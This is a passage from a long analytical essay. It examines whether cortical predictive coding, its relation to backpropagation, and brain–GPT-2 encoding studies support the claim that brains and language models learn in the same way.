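*Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* reports similar evidence from hearing. Researchers linked sound to running and found that neurons in the auditory cortex responded when the sound didn't match the movement. The response could be larger when the visual scene also failed to match the movement, which suggests that the two senses share information about errors. The journal's editors called the support for predictive processing "convincing", but noted that some of the data have alternative explanations.

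### Surprise or rest?

The main rival explanation for many supposed error signals is adaptation, in which a neuron responds less each time the same stimulus is repeated. Suppose that neurons tuned to right-leaning stripes fire 10 times at the first presentation, then 6, then 4. Neurons tuned to left-leaning stripes have not adapted, so they fire 10 times when left-leaning stripes appear. The response jumps from 4 to 10 at the surprising stimulus without any prediction being involved.

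This is a problem for the oddball experiment, in which a different stimulus interrupts a series of identical ones. In people, an odd tone produces an extra negative voltage at the scalp, called the mismatch negativity, which many researchers interpret as a prediction error. Neurons that rested during the repeated tones could produce at least part of this voltage.

Researchers can separate the two by playing the odd tone among many different tones, all equally rare. The neurons tuned to it have then adapted about as much as in the usual experiment, but the tone doesn't break a pattern. If the usual experiment still produces a larger response, adaptation probably isn't the whole explanation. Recordings from single neurons in rats and mice have shown this larger response, and the excess grows from the midbrain to the auditory cortex. In rats, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain,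 suppresses predictable sounds more efficiently than the auditory cortex.

Leaving a stimulus out also avoids the problem, because a rested neuron then has nothing to respond to. In one experiment, researchers showed mice the same sequence of images over several days. Activity in the upper layers of V1 rose when a missing image was due, but when the researchers substituted a different image, they found no significant error response. The neurons seem to have learned when to expect an image but not which image to expect.

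### A surprising repetition

In the hardest test so far, the surprise is a repeated pattern where the animal expects a change. In *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*, Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed 16 mice and two macaques sequences of four striped patterns. Half of the mice saw stripes that leaned right three times and then left, and the other half saw the reverse. Each mouse saw its sequence 2,000 times over five sessions, and the monkeys saw theirs 2,850 times over three. On the recording day, the fourth pattern unexpectedly matched the first three in a fifth of the sequences.

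Adaptation and predictive coding imply opposite results here. The usual fourth pattern differs from the first three, so it activates rested neurons, but the animals should have learned to expect it. The surprising fourth pattern repeats the first three, so it activates tired neurons. To control for this tiredness, the researchers compared the surprising repetition with the fourth pattern in a separate block where all four patterns were always the same. The animals' pupils reacted to both the change and the surprising repetition, so the animals had probably noticed both.

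| | Usual change (right, right, right, left) | Surprising repetition (right, right, right, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Are the responding neurons rested? | Yes | No |
| Response implied by predictive coding | Weak, because the animal expects it | Strong, because it violates the pattern |
| Share of neurons that detected it in mice | About half | About 6 per cent |
| Where it first appeared in mice | V1 | AM, a higher visual area |

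In mice, the response to the surprising repetition appeared after 336 milliseconds in AM, the highest visual area in the recordings, and after 394 milliseconds in LM, a lower area. It did not appear in V1 in the average across neurons. In monkeys it was also absent from the first two visual areas, and it was strongest at the front of the brain. It appeared in one frontal area after only 32 milliseconds, which is surprisingly fast for a visual signal to get that far. The order suggests that the surprise signal travelled down from higher areas, whereas in predictive coding errors travel up.

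The researchers also looked for the subtraction that Attinger and colleagues had seen signs of. In the mice, they identified two classes of inhibitory neuron that could perform it, including the class that had become less active when the virtual scene froze. Neither class became less active during a surprise, and both became more active during the usual change.

The group that produced these results has a stake in the theory, because its senior member, André Bastos, was lead author on an influential 2012 proposal about which layers of the cortex compute predictions and errors. The new recordings contradict much of that proposal, at least for patterns that an animal merely watches. Westerberg and colleagues mention two earlier studies of individual neurons, one in macaque visual areas and one in an auditory area, that also failed to find this sort of surprise in sensory cortex.

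A defender of predictive coding could say that V1 predicts only over short periods and always predicts that the last pattern will continue. The change from right to left would then be an error every time, however often the animal has seen it. But this makes adaptation itself a prediction, the simplest one possible, that the same input will come again. Such responses persist under deep anaesthesia, when signals from higher areas are weak, and they don't require any knowledge of tigers.

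Westerberg and colleagues list other limits. The surprise they tested was an unexpected repetition, and sensory cortex might still respond to an unexpected change. Attention might also matter, since the animals had no reason to care about the stripes. The mice in Keller's experiments were controlling what they saw, and V1 may be better at predicting the results of an animal's own movements than a sequence of images chosen by somebody else.

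The preprint's title has changed with each version. The first version was called *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*. By September 2025 the title was *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, which drops the claim that expectation isn't the driver. The abstract still reports that responses to the surprising repetition occurred only in higher areas, that more than half of all neurons responded to the fully predictable change, and that there was no evidence of subtraction.

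### Rhythms and blood flow

Evidence of prediction may lie in the brain's electrical rhythms rather than in firing rates. Members of the same group later analysed these rhythms in 14 mice from this experiment. After surprises, including the surprising repetition, fast rhythms (about 30 to 60 cycles per second) became stronger and slower rhythms became weaker. The researchers interpret this as "predictive routing", in which slow rhythms from higher areas inhibit the neurons that would respond to expected input, leaving those that respond to unexpected input able to fire.

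Predictive routing keeps the expectations but replaces the subtraction with a kind of gate. It is the group's own theory, so other groups need to test it. Electrical rhythms partly reflect the signals an area receives, so a stronger rhythm in V1 does not show that V1 computed the error itself.

Brain scans of people support a similar conclusion. Many studies have found more activity in visual cortex when an image is surprising, but Richter, Kietzmann and de Lange (2024), in *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex*, note that it is largely unclear what each level of the hierarchy predicts. They used an artificial network to measure how surprising an image was in its simple features, such as edges, and in its more abstract ones. Even the early visual areas, which specialise in edges, responded to surprise in the abstract features. They suggest that higher areas work out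 the error and then broadcast it to lower ones. Scans measure blood flow, which is affected by signals from elsewhere in the brain. This may be why they show surprise in early areas where Westerberg and colleagues found few neurons firing.

### Does the cortex learn from its errors?

None of these experiments tests whether prediction errors cause learning. A first step is to follow the same neurons for several days while something surprising becomes familiar. In *Responses to Pattern-Violating Visual Stimuli Evolve Differently Over Days*, Gillon, Pina and colleagues (2024) did this in V1 of 11 mice. They recorded from two parts of a common type of neuron: the cell body, where signals from the eyes tend to be combined, and the far ends of its branches near the surface of the brain, where many signals from higher areas arrive.

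The mice watched sequences of four images and a blank grey screen. Each image was made of small striped patches. The patches leaned in roughly the same direction throughout a sequence, but that direction varied between sequences. After six days, the researchers began to replace the fourth image in about 7 per cent of the sequences with one whose patches were in new places and turned by 90 degrees. Because no image was repeated exactly, adaptation was less of a problem than in an ordinary oddball experiment.

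Over three days of recording, the cell bodies' responses to expected and unexpected images became more similar, while the branches' responses became more different. The researchers trained a program to identify which way the stripes in an unexpected image leaned from the neural activity. Its accuracy with activity from the branches started at or near chance and reached about 60 per cent by the second day, while its accuracy with activity from the cell bodies fell from near 60 per cent to about chance. Gillon and colleagues say they would need more data to confirm these trends.

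The change in the cell bodies fits an error signal, which should shrink as the animal learns. But in the upper layers, their responses to the ordinary images also tended to decline, so part of the change may be general familiarity. The average difference between the cell bodies' responses to expected and unexpected images was also not statistically significant on any of the three days. The branches were recorded in five mice and the cell bodies in the other six, so nobody saw the two parts of a single neuron change in opposite directions. The unexpected images did not affect the mice's running or their pupils, so movement is unlikely to have caused the results, but there was also no outward sign that the mice were surprised.

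The experiment shows that V1 changes with experience even when an animal gets no reward for learning. That fits the theory, but it does not show that prediction errors caused the change. To establish that, researchers would have to block or create an error signal and see whether the animal learns something different. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues did the equivalent for reward in 2013. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if they already expect the reward that follows it. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons at the time of the reward, imitating a reward prediction error, the rats learned about the cue anyway. A similar result for errors about sights or sounds would be much stronger evidence for Alexander's view than any recording.

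Some of the recordings it would build on are public. The data from Gillon's mice and Westerberg's mice came from OpenScope, a programme at the Allen Institute in Seattle that records brain activity for researchers who could not record it themselves. Jérôme Lecoq, who presented OpenScope at a meeting summarized in *ODIN* (2024), compares it to an astronomical observatory. In 2025 a large group of neuroscientists, including Bastos, published a plan to use OpenScope to settle some of the disagreements about predictive processing. They proposed to test whether the cortex handles surprises in a sequence, mismatches with an animal's own movement and missing stimuli in the same way. Experiments so far have differed in species, brain area and type of surprise, so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

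### Could the theory be wrong?

Gillon and colleagues offered an explanation for each of their results. Over three days, the cell bodies' responses to surprising images fell, as prediction errors should with learning. The branches' responses rose, which surprised the researchers, but they suggested that the branches carry predictions and that the mice were learning to predict the unexpected images. Responses changed much less when the mice saw a field of moving squares, some of which occasionally reversed direction. The researchers suggested that the mice already knew about such movement and could never predict its timing. Each explanation is reasonable, and the researchers were open about which simple versions of the theory their data contradict. But if the theory can explain a rise, a fall or little change after the fact, none of these results gives it much support.

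Critics have made this complaint about the theory as a whole. In *Unification by Fiat* (2020), Piotr Litwin and Marcin Miłkowski argue that predictive processing is only loosely connected to its own mathematics and to the biology supposed to implement it. Two explanations can therefore share its vocabulary but little else. In the same year, Kevin Walsh reviewed the recordings from people and animals with colleagues including Andy Clark, whose book had persuaded Alexander. They described the evidence as limited, partly because the theory's distinctive claims are so hard to test.

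Predictive coding implies that an expected stimulus produces a small response. If the response is large, a defender can say that the brain gave the signal high precision, which multiplied a small error. Since nobody can measure precision directly, this explanation could fit almost any result.

Howard Bowman and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?*, that researchers can test the explanation from precision, because higher precision should make a response faster as well as larger. The food example from Bogacz's model shows why. The animal expects 20 millimetres, with precision 4, and observes 26. If the observation has precision 1, its weighted error starts at 1 × 6 = 6. How fast the estimate settles depends on the sum of the two precisions, which is 5. If the observation's precision rises to 4, the weighted error starts at 4 × 6 = 24 and the sum is 8, so the estimate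 settles in five eighths of the time. A response that is larger but no faster would count against the explanation.

Westerberg and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that low precision could explain the missing response to the surprising repetition. They argue that precision in these models is always greater than zero, so it can shrink an error but never remove it. That is mathematically correct, but a small enough error would be impossible to detect in 16 mice.

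Others, including Clark, defend the theory by separating the broad idea from the detailed models. The Westerberg study supports them up to a point. It tested a specific proposal about layers, cell types and the direction of signals, and found that much of it failed. But if researchers respond to each failure by proposing a new circuit, they never test the broad idea. It would help if they agreed in advance on what each hypothesis implies. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) is a step toward this. It uses a fixed glossary of terms and has several language models score how well published papers support each hypothesis.

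### "A key organizing principle"

Alexander's 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten describes predictive coding as something "neuroscience increasingly considers a key organizing principle of the brain". This is a defensible report of scientific opinion. Gillon and colleagues write that hierarchical prediction "is believed to be a major function of the neocortex", and Westerberg and colleagues, who set out to test predictive coding, call it a popular framework. But many researchers who find the idea attractive still treat it as a hypothesis. Michael Berry, who has studied the retina for more than 20 years, was so impressed by the retina's ability to predict upcoming images that he began looking for the same ability in the cortex of mice. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he writes only that prediction "might also be a feature of neocortical circuits".

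Alexander's next step is harder to defend. He quotes Wikipedia's definition, in which the brain constantly updates a "mental model", and takes updating to mean that synapses change. It could also mean revising a guess about what is out there, as Amundsen did in the whiteout. The definition presents this as a theory, but Alexander states it as fact and calls it the most powerful of the brain's learning algorithms. No experiment described here compares it with any other, and the evidence that errors in predicting sensory input change synapses is much weaker than the evidence that the cortex has expectations.

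The evidence also depends on the kind of prediction. Westerberg and colleagues found almost no sign of prediction errors in early visual cortex when animals watched a sequence of images chosen by somebody else. Among these experiments, this is the closest equivalent to a language model learning from text it cannot influence. The evidence is better when an animal's own running moves the scene.

It is still reasonable to suspect that the cortex learns partly by prediction. Sensory input is plentiful and unlabeled, and artificial networks can learn a great deal from such data. But Alexander cannot rely much on the success of these networks. If neuroscientists treat the success of language models as support for predictive coding, as Millidge and colleagues do, their confidence in predictive coding is not independent evidence that language models work like brains.

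## Whether brains and language models learn by the same rule

Even if the cortex learns by predicting its input, it might change its connections in a very different way from the program that trains a language model, which would make the second of Alexander's four premises false. In 2021 a mathematical result seemed to rule that out. In *Predictive Coding Has Been Unified With Backpropagation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger lsusr called predictive coding and backpropagation separate hardware implementations of "what is ultimately the same algorithm". Alexander linked to the post from his blog.

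Both methods address credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each of a network's millions of connections should change after a wrong answer to make the next answer better.

### Backpropagation in the smallest case

The smallest network in which this problem arises has one input, one hidden unit and one output in a row. The hidden unit's activity is the input times a first weight, and the output is that activity times a second weight. If the input and both weights are 1 and the target is 2, the output is 1 and the error is 1.

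Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to how much a small increase in it would reduce the loss, which here is half the squared error. For the second weight, that depends on the activity of the hidden unit:

change in second weight = output error × hidden activity = 1 × 1 = 1

The first weight affects the output only through the second, so the second weight comes into the calculation:

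change in first weight = output error × second weight × input = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

The program multiplies both numbers by a small learning rate before applying them. In a deeper network, the chain of multiplications runs back through every layer. A language model's output error is the difference between the probabilities it gave and the token that came next, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

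### Why a brain would struggle to do this

The first weight's change depends on the second weight and on an error at the far end of the network. A synapse seems to have no access to either. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) explain that a biological synapse changes according to the two neurons it connects, while backpropagation also uses the weights and activities of other neurons. Chemicals such as dopamine can reach many synapses at once, but Rosenbaum notes in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* that researchers don't think these chemicals are specific enough to give each synapse its own instruction.

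Astral Codex Ten's *[LINK] Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation* gives a different reason, that neuron A can send signals to neuron B "but not vice versa". This is true of a single nerve fibre, but the cortex has plenty of fibres running the other way, including the ones that carry anticipation to V1 from the front of a mouse's brain. The difficulty is that, to deliver the right error to the hidden unit, a return connection would need the same strength as the forward connection it accompanies, even though the two are separate synapses. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

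Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation runs forward, stores every unit's activity, and then runs backward using the stored values. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists this among the features that a biological model has to replace, since an animal's senses don't pause while it learns. These difficulties don't rule out that a brain could do something close to backpropagation, but it would need extra mechanisms.

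### Settling before learning

A predictive coding network handles the same example differently. During training, researchers fix the input at 1 and the output at the target, 2, and let the hidden unit's activity, h, change. There are now two errors. One is the gap between h and the 1 that the first weight predicts from the input. The other is the gap between the target and the output that the second weight predicts from h. The network reduces their total:

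total = ½ (h − 1)² + ½ (2 − h)²

At first h is 1, so the first error is zero and the second is 1. The second error pulls h upward. As h rises, the first error grows and pulls it back, and the two balance at h = 1.5, where both errors are 0.5. Only then do the weights change. Each change is the error at the receiving end times the activity at the sending end:

change in first weight = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
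change in second weight = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

Every number in these two lines is available at the connection that uses it. But backpropagation changed both weights by 1, while the predictive coding network puts a larger share of the correction on the second weight, so slower learning alone can't explain the difference.

Predictive coding also still needs a return route. The output error, multiplied by the second weight, has to reach the hidden unit before that unit's value can change. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that an ordinary network's calculation runs in one direction, whereas the predictive coding version contains loops because the errors run backward. No signal travels the wrong way along a fibre, but separate error neurons send signals back, so Alexander's summary that predictive coding manages "without needing backwards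 information transfer" is wrong as it stands.

Alexander and lsusr were both excited about the paper, but its first author conceded in a comment on Alexander's post that predictive coding has the same weight transport problem as backpropagation, in which the connections that carry errors backward need weights that match the forward ones. He added that predictive coding needs one error neuron for every prediction neuron, which he thought was too precise for a brain. A LessWrong reader quoted part of his comment in the discussion of lsusr's post.

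These networks also predict in the opposite direction from the brain theory. In Rao and Ballard's network, the upper level predicts the photograph, whereas a network trained to name what is in a photograph starts with the photograph and predicts the name. The equations are the same, and they also allow the next word or the next sound to be the target. But the results that compare predictive coding with backpropagation mostly concern these reversed networks, which learn from answers that somebody has supplied.

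### How the two methods came to look identical

Whittington and Bogacz were the first to show that a predictive coding network could approximate backpropagation using only signals local to each connection. Their network was a simple stack of layers. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge et al., 2020) extended the result to almost any network trainable by backpropagation, including networks that branch or process sequences. The LessWrong post was based on this paper.

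It relied on the fixed prediction assumption. In the small example, the network first runs forward, giving 1 at the hidden unit and 1 at the output, and then holds those two predictions constant. The output error therefore stays at 1 however much the hidden unit changes. The hidden unit rises until its own error balances the output error, which happens at h = 2, 1 above its prediction. The first weight changes by 1 × 1 = 1. The second changes by the output error times the hidden unit's original activity, also 1 × 1 = 1. Backpropagation gives exactly the same changes.

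This agreement requires the second weight's update to use the hidden unit's earlier activity, 1, instead of its current activity, 2. With the current activity, the weight would change by 2. The network also has to keep its predictions fixed as its activity changes, although in predictive coding, updating those predictions is supposed to be how a brain reaches a better interpretation of what it sees. Millidge and colleagues mention another way to get an exact match, without fixing the predictions, but it works only for the first step of settling.

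In 2022, Rosenbaum found that the fixed version could be reduced further. If the hidden activities move by the full amount of their errors at each step, the network reaches the exact backpropagation values in as many steps as it has layers. Each layer's error then changes only once, starting at the output and moving back to the input. Rosenbaum describes the procedure as "just backpropagation with extra steps", where the extra steps compute only zeros. Any arrangement of neurons that could do this could also do backpropagation directly, so it is hard to see why the procedure would be more biologically plausible.

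He also found that in the version of the theory that matches backpropagation, the precision of the hidden layers has no effect on what the network learns. If the hidden unit's prediction has a precision of 4 instead of 1, the unit settles at 1.25 instead of 2, but its weighted error is still 1 (4 × 0.25), and the weights change by the same amounts. Precision is the part of the theory that Alexander and others use to explain attention, autism and psychosis.

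Without the assumption, ordinary predictive coding still trained Rosenbaum's five-layer network to recognise handwritten digits about as accurately as backpropagation did, though it changed the weights differently and took 31 seconds instead of 8. It failed on a larger network that sorted small photographs, where the loss kept growing. With the assumption, predictive coding trained the larger network successfully, but took 848 seconds, compared with 58 for backpropagation.

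The error units in these networks may not behave as the popular account of predictive coding suggests. Rosenbaum gave a large network, already trained by other researchers, a photograph of a triceratops with the label "triceratops". The combination was unsurprising, but the errors were largest at the pixels showing the animal. An error that approximates backpropagation measures how much the loss depends on a unit, and the loss depends heavily on the triceratops. Labeling a photograph of a carousel "bald eagle" did make the errors much larger overall. He tried only a few images, but the results suggest that a neuron carrying this kind of error could respond strongly to a fully expected stimulus.

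### What people concluded from it

lsusr wrote that the 2020 paper "permanently fuses" artificial intelligence and neuroscience into a single mathematical field. Alexander was less excited. He warned that he knew "almost nothing about backpropagation or the math behind the unification", and thought the two fields remained very different in practice. But he did conclude that the research was some evidence that artificial and natural intelligence "are already more similar than we thought".

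One LessWrong reader listed possible reasons why people seem to need less data than artificial networks to learn a game such as StarCraft, including that brains might have a better learning algorithm than backpropagation. He thought the paper ruled this out, reasoning that brains use predictive coding and predictive coding is basically backpropagation, so brains can't be using anything dramatically better. Another reader replied that the paper showed only that one specific algorithm was basically backpropagation. That reply is right, because the first reader's argument works only if the brain uses the particular form of predictive coding that matches backpropagation, and the recordings from mice and monkeys leave it uncertain whether the cortex computes suitable errors at all. Matching backpropagation also took about a hundred times as much computation, because the network had to go through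 many rounds of settling for each input. One reader doubted for this reason that a brain would do it, although a physical circuit might settle quickly where a computer has to simulate every step.

Millidge, who also wrote the review of predictive coding with Seth and Buckley, later criticized his own result. His *Thoughts on future of PC* (Beren, 2023) argues that the assumptions needed to approximate backpropagation remove most of the biological plausibility and leave "a bad version of backprop" with the same restrictions. He called the approach "largely a dead end" and thought the field had made almost no progress on how the brain assigns credit. He had lost confidence that the brain learns by imitating backpropagation, but still considered it likely that the cortex learns by predicting its senses. He credited Friston with expecting, long before the success of GPT, that a system could learn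 so much by prediction.

### A better rule than backpropagation?

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that if the unmodified network differs from backpropagation, the difference might be useful. Bogacz, who had helped start the search for an approximation to backpropagation seven years earlier, is a co-author.

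Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. Suppose the bear's network has one hidden unit between the sight of the river and the two expectations, with every weight at 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the hidden unit to the sound, which makes sense, but it also weakens the connection from the sight to the hidden unit. The bear's expectation of smelling salmon therefore falls too, even though it did smell salmon. With small learning steps, that expectation falls half as much as its expectation of hearing water.

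In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles at two thirds, a compromise between the 1 that the sight predicts, the 0 that would fit the silence and the 1 that would fit the smell. It then predicts too little salmon, and the resulting error at the smell strengthens the connection there while the other two weaken. The expectation of salmon now falls only one seventh as much as the expectation of water. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration because the network's activity moves towards the pattern it should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

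They report that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network, with a larger advantage in deeper networks. It also did better when the network learned from one example at a time, had few examples, or alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, where learning one set tends to erase the other. Animals learn under these conditions, but language models are trained under nearly the opposite ones, with enormous amounts of text and changes averaged over large batches. Beren says the method has no particular advantage with large batches, so it could be a better rule for animals without being better for a language model like GPT-2.

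Song and colleagues also compared the two rules with data from people. In one experiment, participants moved a stick towards a target while something disturbed the movement, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, the disturbance that had gone with blue sometimes came with a red background. After these mismatched trials, people moved differently on blue trials, even though they had not seen blue during the mismatch. A small predictive coding network did the same, because the disturbance activated the hidden unit for the blue situation and the unit's connections could then change. Under backpropagation that unit stayed inactive, so the network learned nothing about the blue situation.

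This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not measure synapses. Other researchers had already explained these results with Bayesian models that make no claims about synapses. The small networks also began with a hidden unit for each situation, though larger, more general networks reportedly behaved similarly. The data suggest that people work out what situation they are in before they learn from it, but several learning rules could allow for that.

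The predictive coding networks in these simulations had matching forward and return weights from the start. Song and colleagues reply that matching weights stay matched, because the rule changes both by the same amount. If the weights don't match at first and all of them slowly decay, the initial differences fade and the shared changes remain. This could solve the weight transport problem, but only if real synapses change in pairs.

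The difference between the two rules may also be one of degree. At the start of settling, the hidden unit in the small example and the output error are both still 1, so the second weight would change by 1 if it were updated then, as in backpropagation. Song and colleagues say that a network whose weights change throughout settling would begin with something like backpropagation and move towards prospective configuration. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a circuit whose error signal can vary in strength. A weak signal gives learning like backpropagation, and a strong one pushes activity towards a target first.

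### How large can these networks get?

Backpropagation trains networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Predictive coding has never trained networks near that size, mainly because of the settling and because errors tend to vanish or explode in deep networks. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained networks of up to 128 layers using a weight-scaling method that engineers had developed for backpropagation. The tasks were simple classification problems, and the method fixed only some of the instabilities they had found. Other researchers are still working on the problem of training deep networks, for example in *SpatialPC* (2026).

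*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) contains the most relevant result for Alexander. It finds that when a layer has a great many units, ordinary predictive coding gives almost the same weight changes as backpropagation, without fixed predictions.

The small example helps to explain why. For a network with one hidden layer and no curved functions, the total error after settling equals the ordinary loss divided by one plus the sum of the squares of the output weights. With one hidden unit and an output weight of 1, the loss of ½ becomes ½ ÷ 2 = ¼, and this division makes the weight changes differ from backpropagation's. If there are instead 100 hidden units, each with an output weight of one hundredth, the output is still 1, but the squares add up to only 0.01. The output error then settles at about 0.99 instead of 0.5.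 Because the correction is spread over so many units, each barely moves, from 1 to 1.01. Each output weight changes by 0.9999, where backpropagation gives 1, and each input weight by 0.0099, where backpropagation gives 0.01.

In deeper networks the mismatch grows with the number of layers and shrinks with their width. The proof covers only linear networks, but Innocenti and colleagues found close agreement in several realistic networks. These included small transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2 and other language models, which learned to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare. Predictive coding can therefore adjust a next-character predictor in nearly the same direction as backpropagation does. However, the researchers trained every network for only 100 steps, and the deepest ones needed up to 100,000 rounds of settling to reach balance. Nobody has used the method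 to train a language model that can hold a useful conversation. Innocenti writes in *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?* (2026) that training wide and deep networks on large datasets as well as backpropagation does "remains an open challenge".

He suggests that the result offers "an elegant way" for a brain to do backpropagation with local changes, because the brain is also much wider than it is deep. The cortex has six layers, and each neuron has something like 10,000 synapses. But the six layers are layers of a sheet, and a signal from the eye passes through several areas of that sheet in turn before a person recognises a face. Song and colleagues, in the paper Bogacz also co-wrote, call the primate visual cortex deep and count it in their method's favour that its advantage grows with depth. Both papers could be right about their own networks, but a brain can't get the full benefit of both,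 because the closer its changes are to backpropagation's, the less prospective configuration can improve on them.

The wide-network result still suggests to me that the 2023 verdict of a dead end came too early. It removes the least natural assumption, though it keeps the matched return weights and the settling. The agreement holds only for networks with suitable proportions and weights of a suitable size. A brain built that way could learn much as GPT-2 did, but the result doesn't establish whether our brains are built that way.

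### No errors on the way up

Whatever learning rule the cortex uses, a language model in use has a different structure from a predictive coding network. A transformer passes activity up through its layers once for each token. Attention lets each layer use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, but no layer receives input from a layer above.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Germany is", gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9, and then receives "Bonn" as the next word. The bottom layer processes "Bonn" just as it would have if the top layer had predicted it. Higher layers may learn to represent the mismatch, because they can use much of what the model computed one token earlier. But the design includes no units for signalling error, and layers don't send predictions down to be compared with the input, whereas this happens at every level of a predictive coding hierarchy.

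While a language model trains, errors change its weights but not the activity of its units. Rosenbaum notes that the activity in one layer of such a network contains no information about later layers, the right answer or the loss, whereas signals from further along can change the activity of neurons in the cortex. When someone uses the finished model, the program computes no errors. It feeds each output token back into the bottom layer, but that token is a word, not a comparison between a word and a forecast.

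Once training is over, the networks Song and colleagues studied behave like ordinary networks. When the target is removed from the small example, the hidden unit falls back to 1, both errors disappear, and the output matches that of an ordinary network with the same weights. This weakens the contrast for networks that predict a label, but it does little to support the analogy with brains, because in the theory Alexander adopted, the brain predicts the sensory input itself. That input is there whenever the eyes are open, so the errors keep shaping what a person sees long after the person has learned what a fox looks like.

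Transformers also differ from brains in their use of attention, which compares each token directly with every earlier token in the input. Innocenti calls this "highly non-local" and says it makes the standard transformer biologically implausible even when trained with predictive coding. So a local learning rule alone would not make a language model resemble a cortex.

### Different rules, similar results

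Alexander could reply that none of this matters much, because two different learning rules might still reach the same result. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2023) gives him some support. It proves that predictive coding networks that settle fully before learning converge to critical points of backpropagation's loss, which are settings of the weights where the loss has zero slope.

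In the small example, any two weights whose product is 2 give the right answer. With many small steps, backpropagation takes the weights from 1 and 1 to about 1.41 and 1.41, while predictive coding takes them to about 1.38 and 1.45. Both networks double whatever number they receive, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

A large network has many more critical points where learning can stop, and they are not all equivalent or even all good solutions. Two networks can also fit the same training data and then differ on something new. They can differ during learning too, as in the bear example, where one network forgets about the salmon for a while and the other hardly does. That difference could matter for an animal, which has to act while it is still learning. The proof also compares two rules only within the same network on the same task. Alexander needs much more than that, because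 brains and language models differ in their design and in what they learn from, as well as perhaps in their rule.

The reply still works for part of his case. If he is claiming that prediction can produce a model of the world, it matters little which learning rule is used, as long as some rule can do it well. His 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten describes only a goal for learning, which could be met by backpropagation, prospective configuration or rules not yet discovered.

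The second, stronger premise is that the cortex learns in much the same way as an artificial network does in training. This may be loosely true, since both probably adjust many connections a little at a time to reduce some kind of error. But there is no direct evidence that they follow the same rule. Neuroscientists don't know how the cortex assigns credit, the 2021 unification worked by turning predictive coding into backpropagation, and the stronger result from 2026 applies to brains only if they have the right sort of errors, return connections and proportions. Alexander's dreaming comparison depends on a shared mechanism, which this evidence doesn't establish.

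## Whether people process language as language models do

Alexander's third premise is that people understand and produce language by predicting words. In 2019 he supported it with a few fill-in-the-blank sentences. Neuroscientists and psycholinguists have much better evidence, mostly from comparing language models with people's brain activity or reading speed. Nearly all of this evidence is about listening and reading, so it doesn't settle whether people also speak by predicting words, as Alexander thinks.

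The evidence bears on whether people represent language much as models do, whether they predict words while they listen and read, and whether they learned their language by predicting it. The last possibility is closest to Alexander's view, because he compares how brains and models learn. Any of the three could be true without the others. For example, a translation program might represent words much as a brain does without ever having predicted the next word, and people might predict how a sentence will end whether or not they learned English by predicting it.

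### From GPT-2's activity to the brain's

Most comparisons with the brain use an encoding model, a statistical fit that predicts recorded brain activity from the internal states of a language model. Researchers record people's brains while they listen to a story, often with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. They run the same story through GPT-2 and save the activity of one layer at each word. In the smallest GPT-2, that is 768 numbers. For each small piece of the brain, they then look for weights that turn these numbers into the recorded signal:

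predicted signal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

Here x₁ is the activity of the layer's first unit and w₁ is its weight. The researchers fit the weights on most of the story, then use them to predict the brain signals for the rest. The model's score is the correlation between these predictions and the recorded signals. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score less than 1. Researchers therefore often divide the score by an estimate of the best possible score. If noise limits every model to 0.4, a model that scores 0.3 has reached 75 per cent of the best possible score.

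A high score means that the layer contains information that varies with the brain's activity, but the brain and the model may have computed that information in different ways. The fitting procedure can also rely on whichever of the 768 numbers improve the fit, and some of those may track something as simple as sentence length.

### Do better predictors fit the brain better?

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. Two were fMRI scans of people reading short passages or listening to stories, and the third came from electrodes on the brains of patients reading single sentences. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, fit the recordings best, and its fit for the short passages reached the estimated ceiling. Models that better predicted the next word also tended to fit the recordings better, with a correlation of about 0.44, whereas skill at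 other language tasks made no clear difference. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system may also be optimized for prediction.

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) reports a similar result from 102 people who each read 400 unconnected sentences. How closely a model resembled the brain depended mainly on how well the model could predict words from context.

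Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found an even stronger relationship but interpreted it differently. They scanned five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They took 97 sets of features from various language systems, including GPT-2 and some translation programs, and measured how well each set fitted the scans and how well it predicted the next word. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85. They also tested how much generally useful information about language each set contained by measuring how well it could predict the other 96, and this correlated about as strongly with fit to the scans (0.86). GPT-2's features may therefore fit the brain because they capture a lot about language, and predicting the next word may be only one good way of finding such features.

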